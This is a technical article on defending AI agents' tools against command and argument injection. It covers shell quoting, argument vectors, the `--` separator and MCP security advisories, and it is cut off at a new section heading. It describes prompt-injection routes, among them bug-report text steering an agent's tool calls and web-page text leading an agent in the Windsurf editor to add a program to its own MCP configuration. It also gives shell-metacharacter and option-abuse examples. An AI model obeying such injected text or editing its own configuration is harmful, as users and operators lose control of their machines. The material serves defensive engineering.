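# Input sanitisation and delimiter-based defences against command injection in AI agents

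## How text becomes a command in an AI agent

Command injection is a security weakness in programs that build commands out of text. Such a program inserts an outside value, such as a name or a search term, into a command that another program will interpret. If the interpreter treats a character inside the value as the end of it, the text after that character can alter the command or add a second one. Security writers often use the term only for operating-system shells, but here it also covers database queries and protocol messages, where the weakness has the same cause.

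An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out actions for it. Agents constantly turn text into commands, and much of that text comes from strangers through web pages, emails, bug reports and the output of other people's tools.

Many of the defences work on delimiters, the characters or sequences that mark where one part of a message ends and the next begins. The quotation mark around a string is a delimiter, and so is the line break after a log entry. Neutralisation means any treatment of untrusted text that stops the receiver from reading part of it as structure. Escaping neutralises text by rewriting special characters so that the receiver restores them as plain data, with nothing lost. Sanitisation removes or replaces parts of the text, which may lose information. Both are meant to protect a sink, the place where text is interpreted as a command, such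 as a shell or a database.

### From model output to effect

An agent works in a loop. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that breaks the user's task into steps and an actor that carries out each step by calling a tool, generating text or querying memory; in simple agents, one model does both. The result of each step goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses the next step based on all of that input. Traditional software mostly follows a sequence that its programmers fixed in advance, but an agent's sequence is decided at run time, so the text it has just read can influence what it does next.

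The running example is a code assistant that a developer has asked to look into a bug. The bug report is an issue in a public project, so anyone with an account could have written it. The assistant fetches the issue, and the model calls a tool, `search_code(pattern, folder)`, to look for the failing function in the source files. The software behind that tool then starts a search program.

A tool call is the model's request for an action. It consists of a tool name and named arguments, usually written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Many agents send these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and calling tools on separate servers. Its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in their July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification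 divides the work between a host (the application that contains the model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (the services that offer tools). In the current revision, each request is self-contained and includes its own protocol version and capabilities, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page.

The client first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which defines the expected arguments and their types. When the model has chosen a tool, the client sends a message whose core looks like this:

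```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_code",
            "arguments": {"pattern": "parse_date", "folder": "src"}}}
```

Between the issue and the search, several components build text and several others take it apart again:

1. The host assembles the model's input. It joins the system instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's request and the text of the issue into one sequence, with role markers to show which part came from where.
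2. The model generates a tool call, token by token. A parser in the host, or in the model provider's interface, extracts the tool name and the arguments.
3. The client writes the message above and sends it. Over HTTP it also copies the tool name into a header, and it copies an argument's value into another header if the server's schema asks for that, as the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page allows.
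4. The server parses the JSON and should check the arguments against the schema. The schema for `pattern` probably asks for a string, and a string can contain any character.
5. The server builds the command. It may write one line of text for a shell, or it may hand the operating system an argument vector, the list of separate strings that a program receives when it starts.
6. The shell, if there is one, splits the line into commands and words. The search program then sorts its arguments into options and values, and very likely interprets the pattern as a regular expression, a small language of its own.
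7. The server wraps the program's output in a result message. The client passes it to the host, the host adds it to the model's input, and the loop starts again.

If the server uses a shell, the value of `pattern` goes through five parsers on this route: the one that reads the model's output, the JSON parser, the shell, the search program's option parser and the regular-expression compiler. The optional HTTP header adds a sixth, and each parser has its own delimiters. Correct JSON encoding protects the value only from being misread by the JSON parser, because that parser undoes the encoding and passes the original characters to the server.

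### Control and data in one string

Suppose the server builds its command by joining the name of the search program, the pattern and the folder, with spaces between them. The server's developer thinks of these as one fixed part and two variable ones, but the shell receives a single string with no record of who wrote each part. It therefore treats a semicolon from a stranger's bug report the same way as one from the server's source code.

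In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann described this mismatch for databases. A database interprets a query as a structured command, while the application that built the query often treats it as a plain string of characters. They gave two reasons why banning dangerous characters works poorly. Banning single quotes rejects legitimate names such as O'Brian. It also leaves numeric values exposed, because queries write numbers without quotes and an attacker doesn't need a quote to inject a command there. The first problem is much worse for code search, because source code is full of quotes, semicolons, brackets and dollar signs, and a search tool that rejects them is of little use.

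Su and Wassermann's own answer begins with a definition. The receiving language has a grammar G = ⟨V, Σ, S, P⟩. V holds the named units of the language, such as "condition" or "number"; Σ holds its basic symbols; S is the unit from which every complete query starts; P is the set of rules by which units expand into smaller ones. A parser that applies these rules to a query produces a parse tree, with the whole query at the root and the individual symbols as leaves. The programmer chooses a set U ⊆ V ∪ Σ of units that an input may form. A query q, built from inputs i₁ … iₙ after the application has passed each through its filter f₁ … fₙ, is then an injection attack if two conditions hold:

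- q has a valid parse tree;
- for some k, the filtered input fₖ(iₖ) appears in q, but no node of the tree with a label in U has exactly that input, no more and no less, as its leaves.

The first condition leaves out broken queries, which would fail anyway. The second carries the idea: an input must stay within one syntactic unit.

Their worked example is a shop's web page that looks up a customer's stored card numbers by user name and card type. With the user name John and the card type 2, the query asks for rows where the name equals 'John' and the type equals 2. In the parse tree, the customer's 2 is the leaf under a number node. The input fills one unit, so the query passes. In the attack, the second input is a 2 followed by the operator OR and a comparison that is always true. AND binds more tightly than OR, so the parser puts OR at the top of the condition, with the entire original condition,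 including the name check and the attacker's 2, on one side and the attacker's comparison on the other. The smallest node that covers the whole input therefore also covers text that the programmer wrote. No unit matches the input exactly, so the test flags an attack, correctly, since the database would return every card number in the table. The programmer had escaped the single quotes in both inputs, but this did not help because the card type appears in the query without quotes.

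Su and Wassermann point out that the definition also applies to the shell. In the code assistant, the pattern `parse_date` passes because it forms one word of the command line. A pattern with an unquoted semicolon can end the search command and begin another, in which case it fails because it spans two commands. A harmless pattern of two words separated by a space also fails, as it should, because the shell would give the search command the second word as a separate argument, in the place where the folder belongs.

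They built a checker, SQLCHECK, to enforce the definition. The application wraps each input in a pair of markers, which stay with the input in the finished query. SQLCHECK parses the query with an extended grammar that allows a pair of markers only around a single permitted unit. If the parse succeeds, it strips the markers and lets the query through. In tests on five web applications, each in two programming languages, it stopped all 36,848 attack attempts and allowed all 7,648 legitimate ones, taking about three milliseconds per query. The attacks were collected from public advisories, and nobody in the test was trying to beat SQLCHECK itself. The paper notes that the markers were random four-letter strings, so an attacker who could try them all would eventually forge one. It suggests escaping any marker that occurs inside an input. Any boundary made of characters, including markers in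 a model's input, needs protection from the text it encloses.

### When one unit is still code

Six years later Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, showed that the parse-tree test misses some attacks and flags some harmless inputs. A function call is a single syntactic unit. If an attacker enters a call that shuts down the database where the programmer expected a PIN, the input exactly fits a node in the tree and passes the test unless the programmer excluded function calls from U. A comparison with a hidden variable can pass in the same way, and an attacker could repeat it with different numbers to find the variable's value by binary search. The test also reports an attack where none exists when an application joins a user's file name and file extension with a dot inside one quoted string, because neither input fills a unit by itself.

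Their refinement is based on what the injected characters do once they are in the program. Only closed values count as harmless. These are terms that are already fully evaluated and contain no free variables, such as a number, a quoted string or the constant TRUE. Every symbol that cannot belong to such a value is code. An attack occurs exactly when at least one symbol copied from an untrusted source ends up as code in the output. Under this rule, the shutdown call and the comparison are attacks, but the file name with its extension is not.

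The paper also proves that, for a simplified version of SQL, an application is open to attack if it always copies some untrusted input verbatim into its output without inspecting it, provided that some input makes it produce a valid program. The proof constructs an attacking input for each kind of value, so raw text is not safe anywhere in a query. The application must either treat the text first or send it separately from the command.

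Applying the definition exactly requires taint tracking, which records which characters came from outside and follows them through every copy. Ray and Ligatti concede that this is hard to implement, and a language model makes it harder. If the model reads the issue and then writes a pattern, no copy operation links the two, even when the characters are identical. The paper also has a broader notion of taint, which spreads through any computation on the data. That notion makes more sense for an agent, and applying it means treating every argument the model writes as untrusted once the model has read anything untrusted.

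Both definitions have two limits when applied to tools. The first is that they have to be applied separately to each parser. The shell treats a search pattern that begins with a hyphen as a single ordinary word, but the search program may still read it as an option. This is argument injection, in which the value turns on a behaviour of the intended program without adding a new command. The second limit is that some tools exist to accept code. The tools page of the MCP specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql` whose argument is an entire query. Ray and Ligatti count such a design as code injection that the programmer expected. There is no boundary inside the query to defend, so safety depends on what the database account is allowed to do.

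### The known classes

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of recognised kinds of software weakness. Six entries cover most of what an agent's tools are exposed to.

| Class | CWE | Sink | Dangerous characters | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command injection | 78 | Operating-system shell | Semicolon, ampersand, vertical bar, dollar sign, backquote, quotes, line break | Start the program directly with an argument vector |
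| Argument injection | 88 | Option parser of the program | Leading hyphen; white space where something splits the text again | Fixed options, and a marker that ends the options |
| SQL injection | 89 | Database | Quotes and comment signs; in a numeric position, anything but a number | Parameters sent apart from the query |
| Line-break injection | 93 | HTTP headers, logs, line-based protocols and files | Carriage return, line feed | Reject or encode line breaks; prefer formats that do not depend on them |
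| Delimiter injection in general | 140 | Any parser that splits text into fields or records | Whatever that parser splits on: comma, tab, colon, line break | Accept only known good input; quote and escape the rest |
| Untrusted input in model prompts | 1427 | Language model | No fixed set; forged role markers, and ordinary sentences | Separate and mark the text; limit what the model can do |

These classes overlap. MITRE's *CWE-144*, on line delimiters, is a special case of the general delimiter entry and also points to MITRE's *CWE-93*, which covers the carriage-return and line-feed pair. The overlap is harmless if a reviewer starts from the sink and asks which characters it treats as structure. Where a program cannot avoid mixing control and data, CWE-144 recommends quoting arguments and escaping special characters, but it also warns about argument injection. Quoting does not prevent this,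 because the shell removes the quotes and passes a leading hyphen on to the program, which may read it as the start of an option.

One of the examples under CWE-93 resembles the code assistant. An automated build job reads what should be a number from a file that came with an outsider's proposed change, then writes it to a settings file with one setting per line. By including a line break in the value, an attacker can add a setting that lets them run code with the job's elevated privileges. MITRE's fix is to check that the file contains only digits, or to take the number from a more trusted source.

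### Who controls the text

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach while the agent is running. A user-level attacker controls some or all of the user's request. Whether that matters depends on where the tool runs. A developer who injects a command into a search on their own laptop gains nothing they did not already have, but on a hosted service the same injection lets them run a command on the operator's machine.

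Someone who attacks through a document does not interact with the agent directly. They write a bug report, a web page or an email and wait for an agent to fetch it. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of outside position as the most constrained but still highly realistic, and whoever wrote the public issue was in that position. Such an attacker can plant instructions for the model, or plain data that does harm only when a later operation uses it.

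Tool servers are the attackers that builders most easily overlook. The names and descriptions of a server's tools enter the model's input before the model calls any tool, so a hostile server can place instructions there as well as in its results. It can also offer a second tool under a familiar name. The Model Context Protocol specification tells clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also advises clients to distinguish tools that share a name, for example by adding a prefix for each server, without relying on the name a server gives itself.

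The same specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and sanitise tool outputs, and recommends that a person be able to refuse any call. Refusal is a weaker safeguard than it sounds here, because a search pattern full of punctuation looks normal to a programmer whether or not it is dangerous. Kim and colleagues also describe an attacker with access to the agent's internals, who can poison the model or its memory. They consider this position the most severe but less practical.

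### Prompt injection and command injection

In prompt injection, text that a language model reads as data changes what the model does. It resembles command injection closely enough that people confuse the defences. The two differ because, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes, language models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A shell has a grammar, so one can define what it means for a value to stay inside its syntactic unit and check that it does. Ordinary sentences in a model's input have no such grammar, so an instruction can be a well-formed part of a bug report and the model can still follow it.

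Each kind of injection can happen alone. If a sentence in the issue leads the assistant to email a private file to a stranger, every message on the way may be correctly built and parsed. A model that never follows planted instructions would still copy an error message from the issue into `pattern`, because that is a sensible thing to search for. If the error message contains a backquote and the server uses a shell, the shell may act on it, even if the issue's author meant no harm.

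The combination of prompt injection and command injection is the more serious case. In the prompt injection, an attacker writes a request to search for a particular string, and the model puts that string into the tool call. The JSON is valid and the schema accepts it. The command injection happens when the server pastes the string into a shell command, and a delimiter in it makes the shell run the text that follows as a second command. A server can prevent this, however the model behaves, by passing the string to the search program in an argument vector. The attacker may still get a search of their choosing or switch on one of the program's options, but they can't use the string to make the shell run a second command.

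Prompt injection succeeds some of the time, so researchers measure how often it succeeds. The AgentDojo benchmark, by Debenedetti and colleagues, places an agent in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and pairs user tasks with attacker goals planted in the data that tools return. The first version had 629 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900. Fixed checks on the outcome give the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved correctly under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of cases where the attacker's goal is achieved.

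*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each case begins with a simulated tool response that contains the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model next calls the harmful tool or, when the aim is to steal data, if it both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker.

AgentDojo's tools are functions that change simulated data, and InjecAgent scores the calls that the model writes. Neither benchmark has a shell that would interpret a semicolon in a search pattern, so an agent could do perfectly on both even if its search server pastes `pattern` directly into a command line.

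## Starting programs without letting text add a command

The search server from the running example holds two values, a pattern and a folder, and has to start a search program with them. Suppose the program is `grep`, a standard Unix search tool. Its option `-r` searches whole folders, and `-F` takes the pattern literally instead of as a regular expression. A server written in Python could start it in any of these ways:

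```python
# Concatenation: one line of text for a shell
subprocess.run("grep -rF " + pattern + " " + folder, shell=True)

# Quoting: the same line, with each value quoted first
subprocess.run("grep -rF " + shlex.quote(pattern) + " "
               + shlex.quote(folder), shell=True)

# Argument vector: separate strings, no shell
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rF", pattern, folder])
```

All of them find `parse_date` in the folder `src`. The differences appear when the pattern contains punctuation.

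### What a shell does with a line

Say the bug report blames the line `$total * rate;` and the model searches for it. With concatenation, the shell receives this:

```
grep -rF $total * rate; src
```

It then works through the line in a fixed order:

1. The shell splits the line into words and commands. Quotes and backslashes take effect here. An unquoted semicolon, ampersand, vertical bar or line break ends one command, and another can follow. In this line the semicolon produces two commands: a search that has lost its folder, and a command called `src`.
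2. It makes substitutions. A dollar sign followed by a name becomes the value of that variable. If the shell finds a command in backquotes, or in parentheses after a dollar sign, it runs the command and inserts the output. The server probably has no variable called `total`, so `$total` disappears.
3. It splits unquoted results of the substitutions again at any white space.
4. It expands wildcards. The asterisk turns into the names of all the files in the current folder.
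5. It removes the quotation marks and starts the program with whatever words are left.

So `grep` takes the first file name in the folder as its pattern and looks for that name in the other files. The shell then tries to start a program called `src` and reports that there isn't one. An ordinary line of code caused this failure, without any attack. An attacker who writes the pattern can choose what comes after the semicolon, or use a command substitution, which needs no separator.

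### Quoting a value correctly

The 2008 edition of The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix shells lists fifteen characters that always need quoting and seven more that need it in some positions. Single quotes handle all of them except the single quote itself, because every character between single quotes stands for itself and a single quote cannot appear there. Putting a backslash before it does not help, as GNU's Bash manual notes, because the backslash is also an ordinary character inside single quotes.

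Suppose the model searches for the error message `can't parse date`, and the program just puts a single quote at each end. The apostrophe closes the quoted part after `can`, and the final quote opens a new part that never ends, so the shell only reports an error. If the value contained a second apostrophe, the quotes would balance, and the shell would interpret the text between the two apostrophes as part of the command line.

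*SC1003*, a help page for the shell script checker ShellCheck, shows the correct way to include an apostrophe in single-quoted text. The quoted part is closed before the apostrophe, the apostrophe is written with a backslash in front, and a new quoted part is opened after it.

```
'can'\''t parse date'
```

The shell reads three pieces, `'can'`, `\'` and `'t parse date'`, which form one word because no space separates them. It then removes the quotes and passes `can't parse date` to `grep` as a single argument. A quoting function therefore only has to replace each single quote in the value with the four characters `'\''` and then add a single quote at each end.

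The quoting rule is complete for a POSIX shell, and most failures come from applying it incorrectly. Some people quote the pattern but not the folder. Others use double quotes, which leave the dollar sign and the backquote active, so substitutions still run. Others add single quotes around the output of a quoting function. The first added quote and the function's opening quote then enclose an empty string, which leaves the value after them unquoted.

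### Leaving the shell out

When an agent starts a program with an argument vector, no shell splits the text or parses it for commands. The operating system passes each string to the program as a separate argument, so a pattern full of semicolons, quotes and line breaks arrives as one argument. This protection covers only how the program is started, and `grep` may still read a pattern that begins with a hyphen as an option.

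A server that starts programs without a shell must use its own code for anything the shell used to do, such as expanding wildcards, redirecting output to a file or piping one program into another. On Unix an argument also cannot contain a zero byte, and Python raises an error if one does. These limits matter little for most tools, and the code is easier to review. A reviewer can search for the calls that start a shell, such as `shell=True` in Python or `child_process.exec` in Node.js, and ask why each one is there. If the code relies on quoting instead, the reviewer has to check every value in every command, because one unquoted value is enough to allow injection.

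Some servers do need a shell, usually for a pipe. The order of the steps above then offers a way to keep the command line constant:

```python
subprocess.run('grep -rF "$PATTERN" "$FOLDER" | head -50', shell=True,
               env={**os.environ, "PATTERN": pattern, "FOLDER": folder})
```

The values are in environment variables, which the shell inserts at step 2. By then it has already looked for separators, at step 1, so a semicolon in the pattern can't begin a command. The double quotes stop the later steps from splitting the value or expanding an asterisk in it. This protection fails if anything passes the result to a shell again, for example through the shell's `eval` command.

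### When a second interpreter reads the result

Quoting protects a value only once, because the shell that reads the value also removes the quotes, and whatever reads it next gets the bare text. Even in a very short command, it is easy to miss how many times a value is interpreted. In a question titled *Aren't single quotes supposed to be "hard" quotes in POSIX shells?*, a user ran the same test line through Bash and through dash, a smaller shell, and got a line break only from dash. The user suspected that the two shells treat single quotes differently. According to the reply, both shells treated the quotes the same way, and the difference came from dash's own `echo` command. The outer shell had reduced a double backslash to a single one, the inner shell had passed the text on unchanged, and `echo` had then turned the backslash and an *n* into a line break.

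If a value has to pass through two shells, it needs quoting twice, first for the inner shell and then for the outer one. The word `can't` has five characters. Quoted once by the rule above, it has ten, and quoted twice it looks like this:

```
''\''can'\''\'\'''\''t'\'''
```

A function can produce these 27 characters reliably, but few people could check them by eye.

A proper argument vector is not enough when the source files are on another machine and the server reaches them through `ssh`, the usual remote-login program. No local shell is involved, but `ssh` joins the words of the remote command with spaces and sends the resulting line to a shell on the other machine, which splits it again. The server has to quote each value for that remote shell or talk to a small service on the other machine that accepts the values as separate fields.

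Windows has a less visible version of the same problem. It gives a new program a single command line, which the program splits itself. When a programmer supplies a list of arguments, the language's library joins them, usually following Microsoft's convention of putting a backslash before a double quote. Ordinary programs undo this correctly, but Windows runs batch files through the command interpreter `cmd.exe`, which does not treat the backslash as an escape. A double quote in an argument then ends the quoted part, and an ampersand after it can begin another command, even though the programmer never asked for a shell.

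In April 2024 RyotaK, a researcher at Flatt Security, published this problem under the name BatBadBut. Rust's maintainers changed their library to return an error when it cannot escape an argument safely. Node.js began to refuse batch files unless the programmer asks for a shell, and Python's maintainers added a warning to the documentation. The problem matters for agents because many MCP servers start through `npx`. On Windows, `npx` is one of the small batch files that npm, the package manager for Node.js, installs to launch command-line tools.

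### Advisories from agent tools

The same mistakes have appeared in the software around agents. In each case, it helps a reviewer to ask where the text came from and what interpreted it.

mcp-remote connects an MCP client on a user's machine to a remote server. If the server requires a login, mcp-remote requests the addresses of its login pages and opens one in the user's browser. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) traces a vulnerability, catalogued as CVE-2025-6514, to the field `authorization_endpoint`, which holds the address of the sign-in page. A hostile server can set this field to a value that runs a command when mcp-remote opens it. The advisory's example uses the scheme `file:` instead of a web scheme and points to a program on the user's disk. The text came from the server, and the sink was the call that opens a browser,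 where few people would look for a shell.

According to JFrog, the attack happens at the start of the connection, before the user has signed in. The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The advisory lists a code fix but no workaround, so users have to upgrade. A developer with similar code should accept only web addresses and pass them to the browser without a shell.

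The Framelink Figma server, which gives coding agents access to design files, had a command injection flaw in its fallback for fetching data. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53967*, the server normally used a built-in function. When that failed, it inserted the address and header values into a command line for `curl`, a download program, and ran it with `child_process.exec`, which starts a shell. *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*, by Imperva, which found the flaw, calls the fallback a design oversight. Tests that only exercise successful downloads would never have reached the fallback, but an attacker probably can quite easily, because a malformed value is itself likely to make the first attempt fail.

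An attacker could send the server a crafted request directly. The Hacker News' *Figma MCP Vulnerability* (2025) describes a second route, in which text the agent reads leads it to make the harmful call. Version 0.6.3 fixed the flaw. A fallback to `curl` does not have to be dangerous, because Node.js also has `execFile`, which, unlike `exec`, takes an argument vector and starts no shell by default.

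The third case, gemini-mcp-tool, lets an agent pass a prompt to Google's Gemini command-line program. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) gemini-mcp-tool execAsync Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (January 2026) reported that the tool started a program using an outside string it had not properly checked (CVE-2026-0755). GitLab's *CVE-2026-0755* (June 2026) describes two places where the prompt could do harm. On Windows, special characters in the prompt could reach `cmd.exe` unquoted and begin a new command. On any system, the Gemini program treats an at sign followed by a path as a request to include that file, so a prompt could pull private files into the conversation.

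In version 1.1.6, the developers removed code that wrapped the prompt in double quotes even though no shell would read it. Without a shell to remove them, such quotes protect nothing and become part of the value. The new version also has stricter quoting for `cmd.exe` and confines file references to the working folder. An argument vector could not have protected the parser that handles these references, because the program receives the prompt intact and only then looks for `@` signs.

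### The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

MCP clients can reach a server over HTTP or over STDIO, the standard input and output of a local program. With STDIO, the client starts the server itself, using a configuration entry that gives the program's name in `command`, its arguments in `args` and its environment variables in `env`. Cantina, a security company, quotes the code that starts the server in the official software development kits (SDKs). The Python SDK passes the fields to the function that creates the process. The TypeScript SDK passes the program and its arguments separately and sets `shell: false`.

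Both kits therefore use an argument vector. On Unix, no punctuation in `args` can make the launch itself start a second command. This isn't guaranteed in general on Windows, where the named program may be a batch file, such as `npx`. But whoever writes the entry already chooses the first command, so they don't need a delimiter.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let people configure their own STDIO server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports more than 30 disclosures to software makers and commands executed on six live platforms. The company's technical account adds that the SDK starts the program before it can tell whether the program is an MCP server, which makes the launch harder to police. If it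 isn't one, the developer gets an error message only after the program has run.

Untrusted text reached the configuration by several routes. Some products had a web form for adding servers. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only HTTP connections in its form, but the software behind the form still accepted STDIO, so the researchers bypassed this limit by changing the connection type in the request. In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could write to the file that holds the MCP configuration. Instructions on a web page led it to add an entry, and the editor started the program named there without asking the user (CVE-2026-30615). If the code assistant in the running example could edit its own configuration, a bug report could be used for the same attack, however carefully its search server handled `pattern`. Cantina cites an earlier advisory for Cursor, another editor, that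 involved the same sequence of steps. The fix stopped the agent from writing such files without approval.

OX Security calls this an architectural flaw in the SDKs of Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP. It proposed that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Failing that, the SDK should require an explicit flag, with a name that makes the danger clear, before running an arbitrary command.

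Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX Security, Anthropic regards the launch as a secure default and input sanitisation as the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this wording is OX Security's and that Anthropic's only word on record is "expected". The protocol's maintainers give more detail in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which states that a malicious server can run any code simply because the client has started it, and that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". That passage mainly concerns attacks between an already connected client and server, so it does not settle who may write the configuration.

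A Model Context Protocol proposal warns that clients with one-click installation can run embedded commands without the user's review or consent. According to Cantina, the resulting rules require these clients to show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval.

Few people dispute the facts, but OX Security and Anthropic disagree about where the vulnerability begins. OX Security places it in the SDK, which would mean that developers who build on the SDK inherit it and that the best repair is one change upstream. Anthropic places it in the developer's own code, at the line that passes untrusted text to the launch function, just as it would be with Python's `subprocess.run`. Anthropic has the better case on the narrow technical point, because a function that starts local programs has no way to determine whether a program's name came from the machine's owner or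 from a web form.

OX Security's evidence is stronger on what happens in practice, because so many separate teams made the same mistake. A flag with an alarming name would not have stopped them all, but it would have given their reviewers something to search for. The company's figures for the scale of the problem call for more caution, partly because it sells a product that detects the pattern. The 150 million downloads include projects whose configuration outsiders cannot change, and the estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is far above the roughly 7,000 servers it describes as publicly accessible.

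Other software makers also rejected the reports. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups their reasons into three types: users are supposed to be able to run code, the library is only a transport layer, or the code runs in a sandbox. OX Security accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but notes that an attacker still gets free computing power.

As long as the SDK stays as it is, developers must do the same work under either position. The `command`, `args`, `env` and working folder fields amount to program code, and only people who may already run programs on that machine should be able to write them. Where users must add servers themselves, Cantina recommends a catalogue from which the user picks an approved entry by its identifier. The platform then fills in the command, so no text from the user reaches the launch.

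### How LiteLLM fixed its case

LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, and it usually runs on a shared machine with its customers' keys. Users could register an MCP server by sending a JSON configuration, and LiteLLM ran whatever program the configuration named (CVE-2026-30623). Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) stress in *Security Update* that the attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. This requirement restricts who can attack, but only weakly when the service gives keys to many people.

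The two founders describe four changes:

- A short list now limits `command` to seven programs that commonly start MCP servers, among them `npx`, `python`, `node` and `docker`. An administrator can add others.
- LiteLLM checks the list when a user creates or changes an entry, and rejects the request if the program is not on it.
- It checks again just before the launch. This catches entries that were already in the database or in a settings file before the list existed.
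- Two functions for trying out a server before saving it now require the administrator role.

The second check is easy to forget and worth copying, because validating input on entry does nothing about data already in the system. The list of permitted programs is weaker than it looks, because `python` and `node` exist to run code and none of the four changes, as the founders describe them, restricts the arguments. OX Security had already defeated similar lists in two other products, Flowise and Upsonic, by using an option of a permitted program. LiteLLM's protection therefore depends mostly on who may submit a configuration.

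The preview functions show how much that question matters. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is a separate advisory about them. From version 1.74.2 until the fix, these functions accepted a complete configuration and started the program it named without checking the user's role. Previews save nothing, so an administrator who checked the registered servers afterwards would have found no trace of one. By June, Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* (2026) listed the flaw as actively exploited.

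Version 1.83.7 is the first stable release with all four changes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) lists 1.18.10 as the vulnerable version, which does not fit the founders' account. The founders' list of patched releases is the safer guide for checking an installation. After the upgrade, existing entries will fail to start if their program is not on the list of allowed programs, and the administrator has to decide for each one whether to change the entry or add its program to the list.

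## Limiting which programs and options an agent can use

An argument vector passes the search pattern to `grep` as a single string but doesn't label it as a pattern. By convention, `grep` treats a string that begins with a hyphen as an option.

Suppose the bug report complains that the project's own `-v` flag prints nothing. The assistant sensibly searches the source files for `-v`, and the server starts `grep` with this vector:

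```python
["grep", "-rF", "-v", "src"]
```

`grep` also has a `-v` option, which prints the lines that do *not* match, so it reads the intended pattern as an option and uses the next string, `src`, as the pattern. With no folder specified, it searches the current one without giving an error message. The assistant gets back every line there that doesn't contain `src`, possibly including passwords from a settings file outside the folder it asked for.

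This is argument injection, although it was unintentional. What an attacker can gain depends on the program's options, and most of the dangerous ones write a file or run a helper program. `grep` has neither kind. ripgrep, another search tool that agents use, has a `--pre` option that runs a program of the caller's choice on each file before searching it. Replacing `grep` with ripgrep for speed could therefore turn a flaw that gives wrong search results into one that lets an attacker run code. The version control programs Git and Mercurial and the login program `ssh` all have documented options for running a command that the caller names, according to *end of options* (2026), an article about how package managers call Git.

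### The `--` separator

Most Unix programs accept two hyphens on their own as the end of the options. The server needs one extra string:

```python
["grep", "-rF", "--", pattern, folder]
```

With the `--` separator in place, `-v` is the pattern and `src` is the folder. The separator has to come before both values, because GNU `grep` also accepts options after the pattern and would read a folder name that starts with a hyphen as an option. It must not come directly after an option that expects a value. In `grep -e -- pattern`, the `-e` option takes the two hyphens as the text to search for, so they no longer act as a separator.

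The POSIX standard for Unix requires its standard option parser, `getopt`, to follow the separator rule (The Open Group, 2024). But programs can use their own parsers, and several common ones behave differently. POSIX also forbids `echo` from treating `--` as a separator, so `echo` prints it (POSIX, quoted in SuikaWiki's *--*).

According to GNU's *Starting points*, the `--` separator "does not really work" with `find`, which lists files by name or age. `find` reads folder names until it reaches a string that starts with a hyphen, which it treats as the beginning of its search conditions. GNU advises putting `./` in front of a doubtful name or using an absolute path, so that the string no longer starts with a hyphen. GNU's version of `find` can also read the folder names from a file, with a zero byte after each one.

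Git causes the most confusion, because it had already given `--` another job. In `git log`, the two hyphens separate revisions (commits or branches) from file paths. An untrusted revision stands before them, where Git still looks for options. Git's own manual recommends a different marker, `--end-of-options`, for such commands. A safe call with both kinds of value needs both markers:

```python
["git", "log", "--end-of-options", revision, "--", path]
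```

Git added the `--end-of-options` marker in version 2.24.0, in November 2019, but `git rev-parse` rejected it until 2.30.0, and `git checkout` and `git reset` until 2.43.1, in February 2024. These dates partly explain why so few tools use it. Of the nineteen package managers that *end of options* surveys, seventeen run `git` by default, and only Go's passes the marker. Go's developers had put `--` before repository addresses since 2019 and added the newer marker in January 2026, after the old protection proved insufficient (CVE-2025-68119). The developers of Composer, a package manager for PHP, called the marker the correct fix for a similar flaw, but they made Composer reject branch names with a leading hyphen instead because it supports older versions of Git.

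In August 2017, the developers of four version control systems disclosed the same flaw on the same day. Each system passed the host name from an address to `ssh`, which could read it as an option. Subversion's developers added the separator `--`, which marks the end of the options. Git's and Mercurial's developers added a check on the format of the host name instead, partly because some versions of `ssh` do not support `--`.

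A check on the characters in an argument also has to consider their position. MITRE's *CWE-88* gives the example of a program that lists files and accepts only names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This keeps out everything a shell would act on, but it admits `-aR`, which makes the program list a whole folder tree. MITRE suggests using an internal function instead of an external program, adding `--`, or requiring a letter or digit at the start. These patterns are easy to get wrong. MITRE's corrected regular expression, for example, also rejects every one-character name. A ban on leading hyphens would also be a poor choice for code search, since people have good reason to search for `-v`.

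The `--` separator cannot help when the untrusted value is meant to be an option. For example, the search tool might have a `flags` argument that lets the model request a case-insensitive search. If the server puts the flags after `--`, `grep` no longer treats them as options. Putting them before `--` lets the model use every option `grep` has, so somebody has to decide which ones to allow.

### Program lists, option filters and handlers

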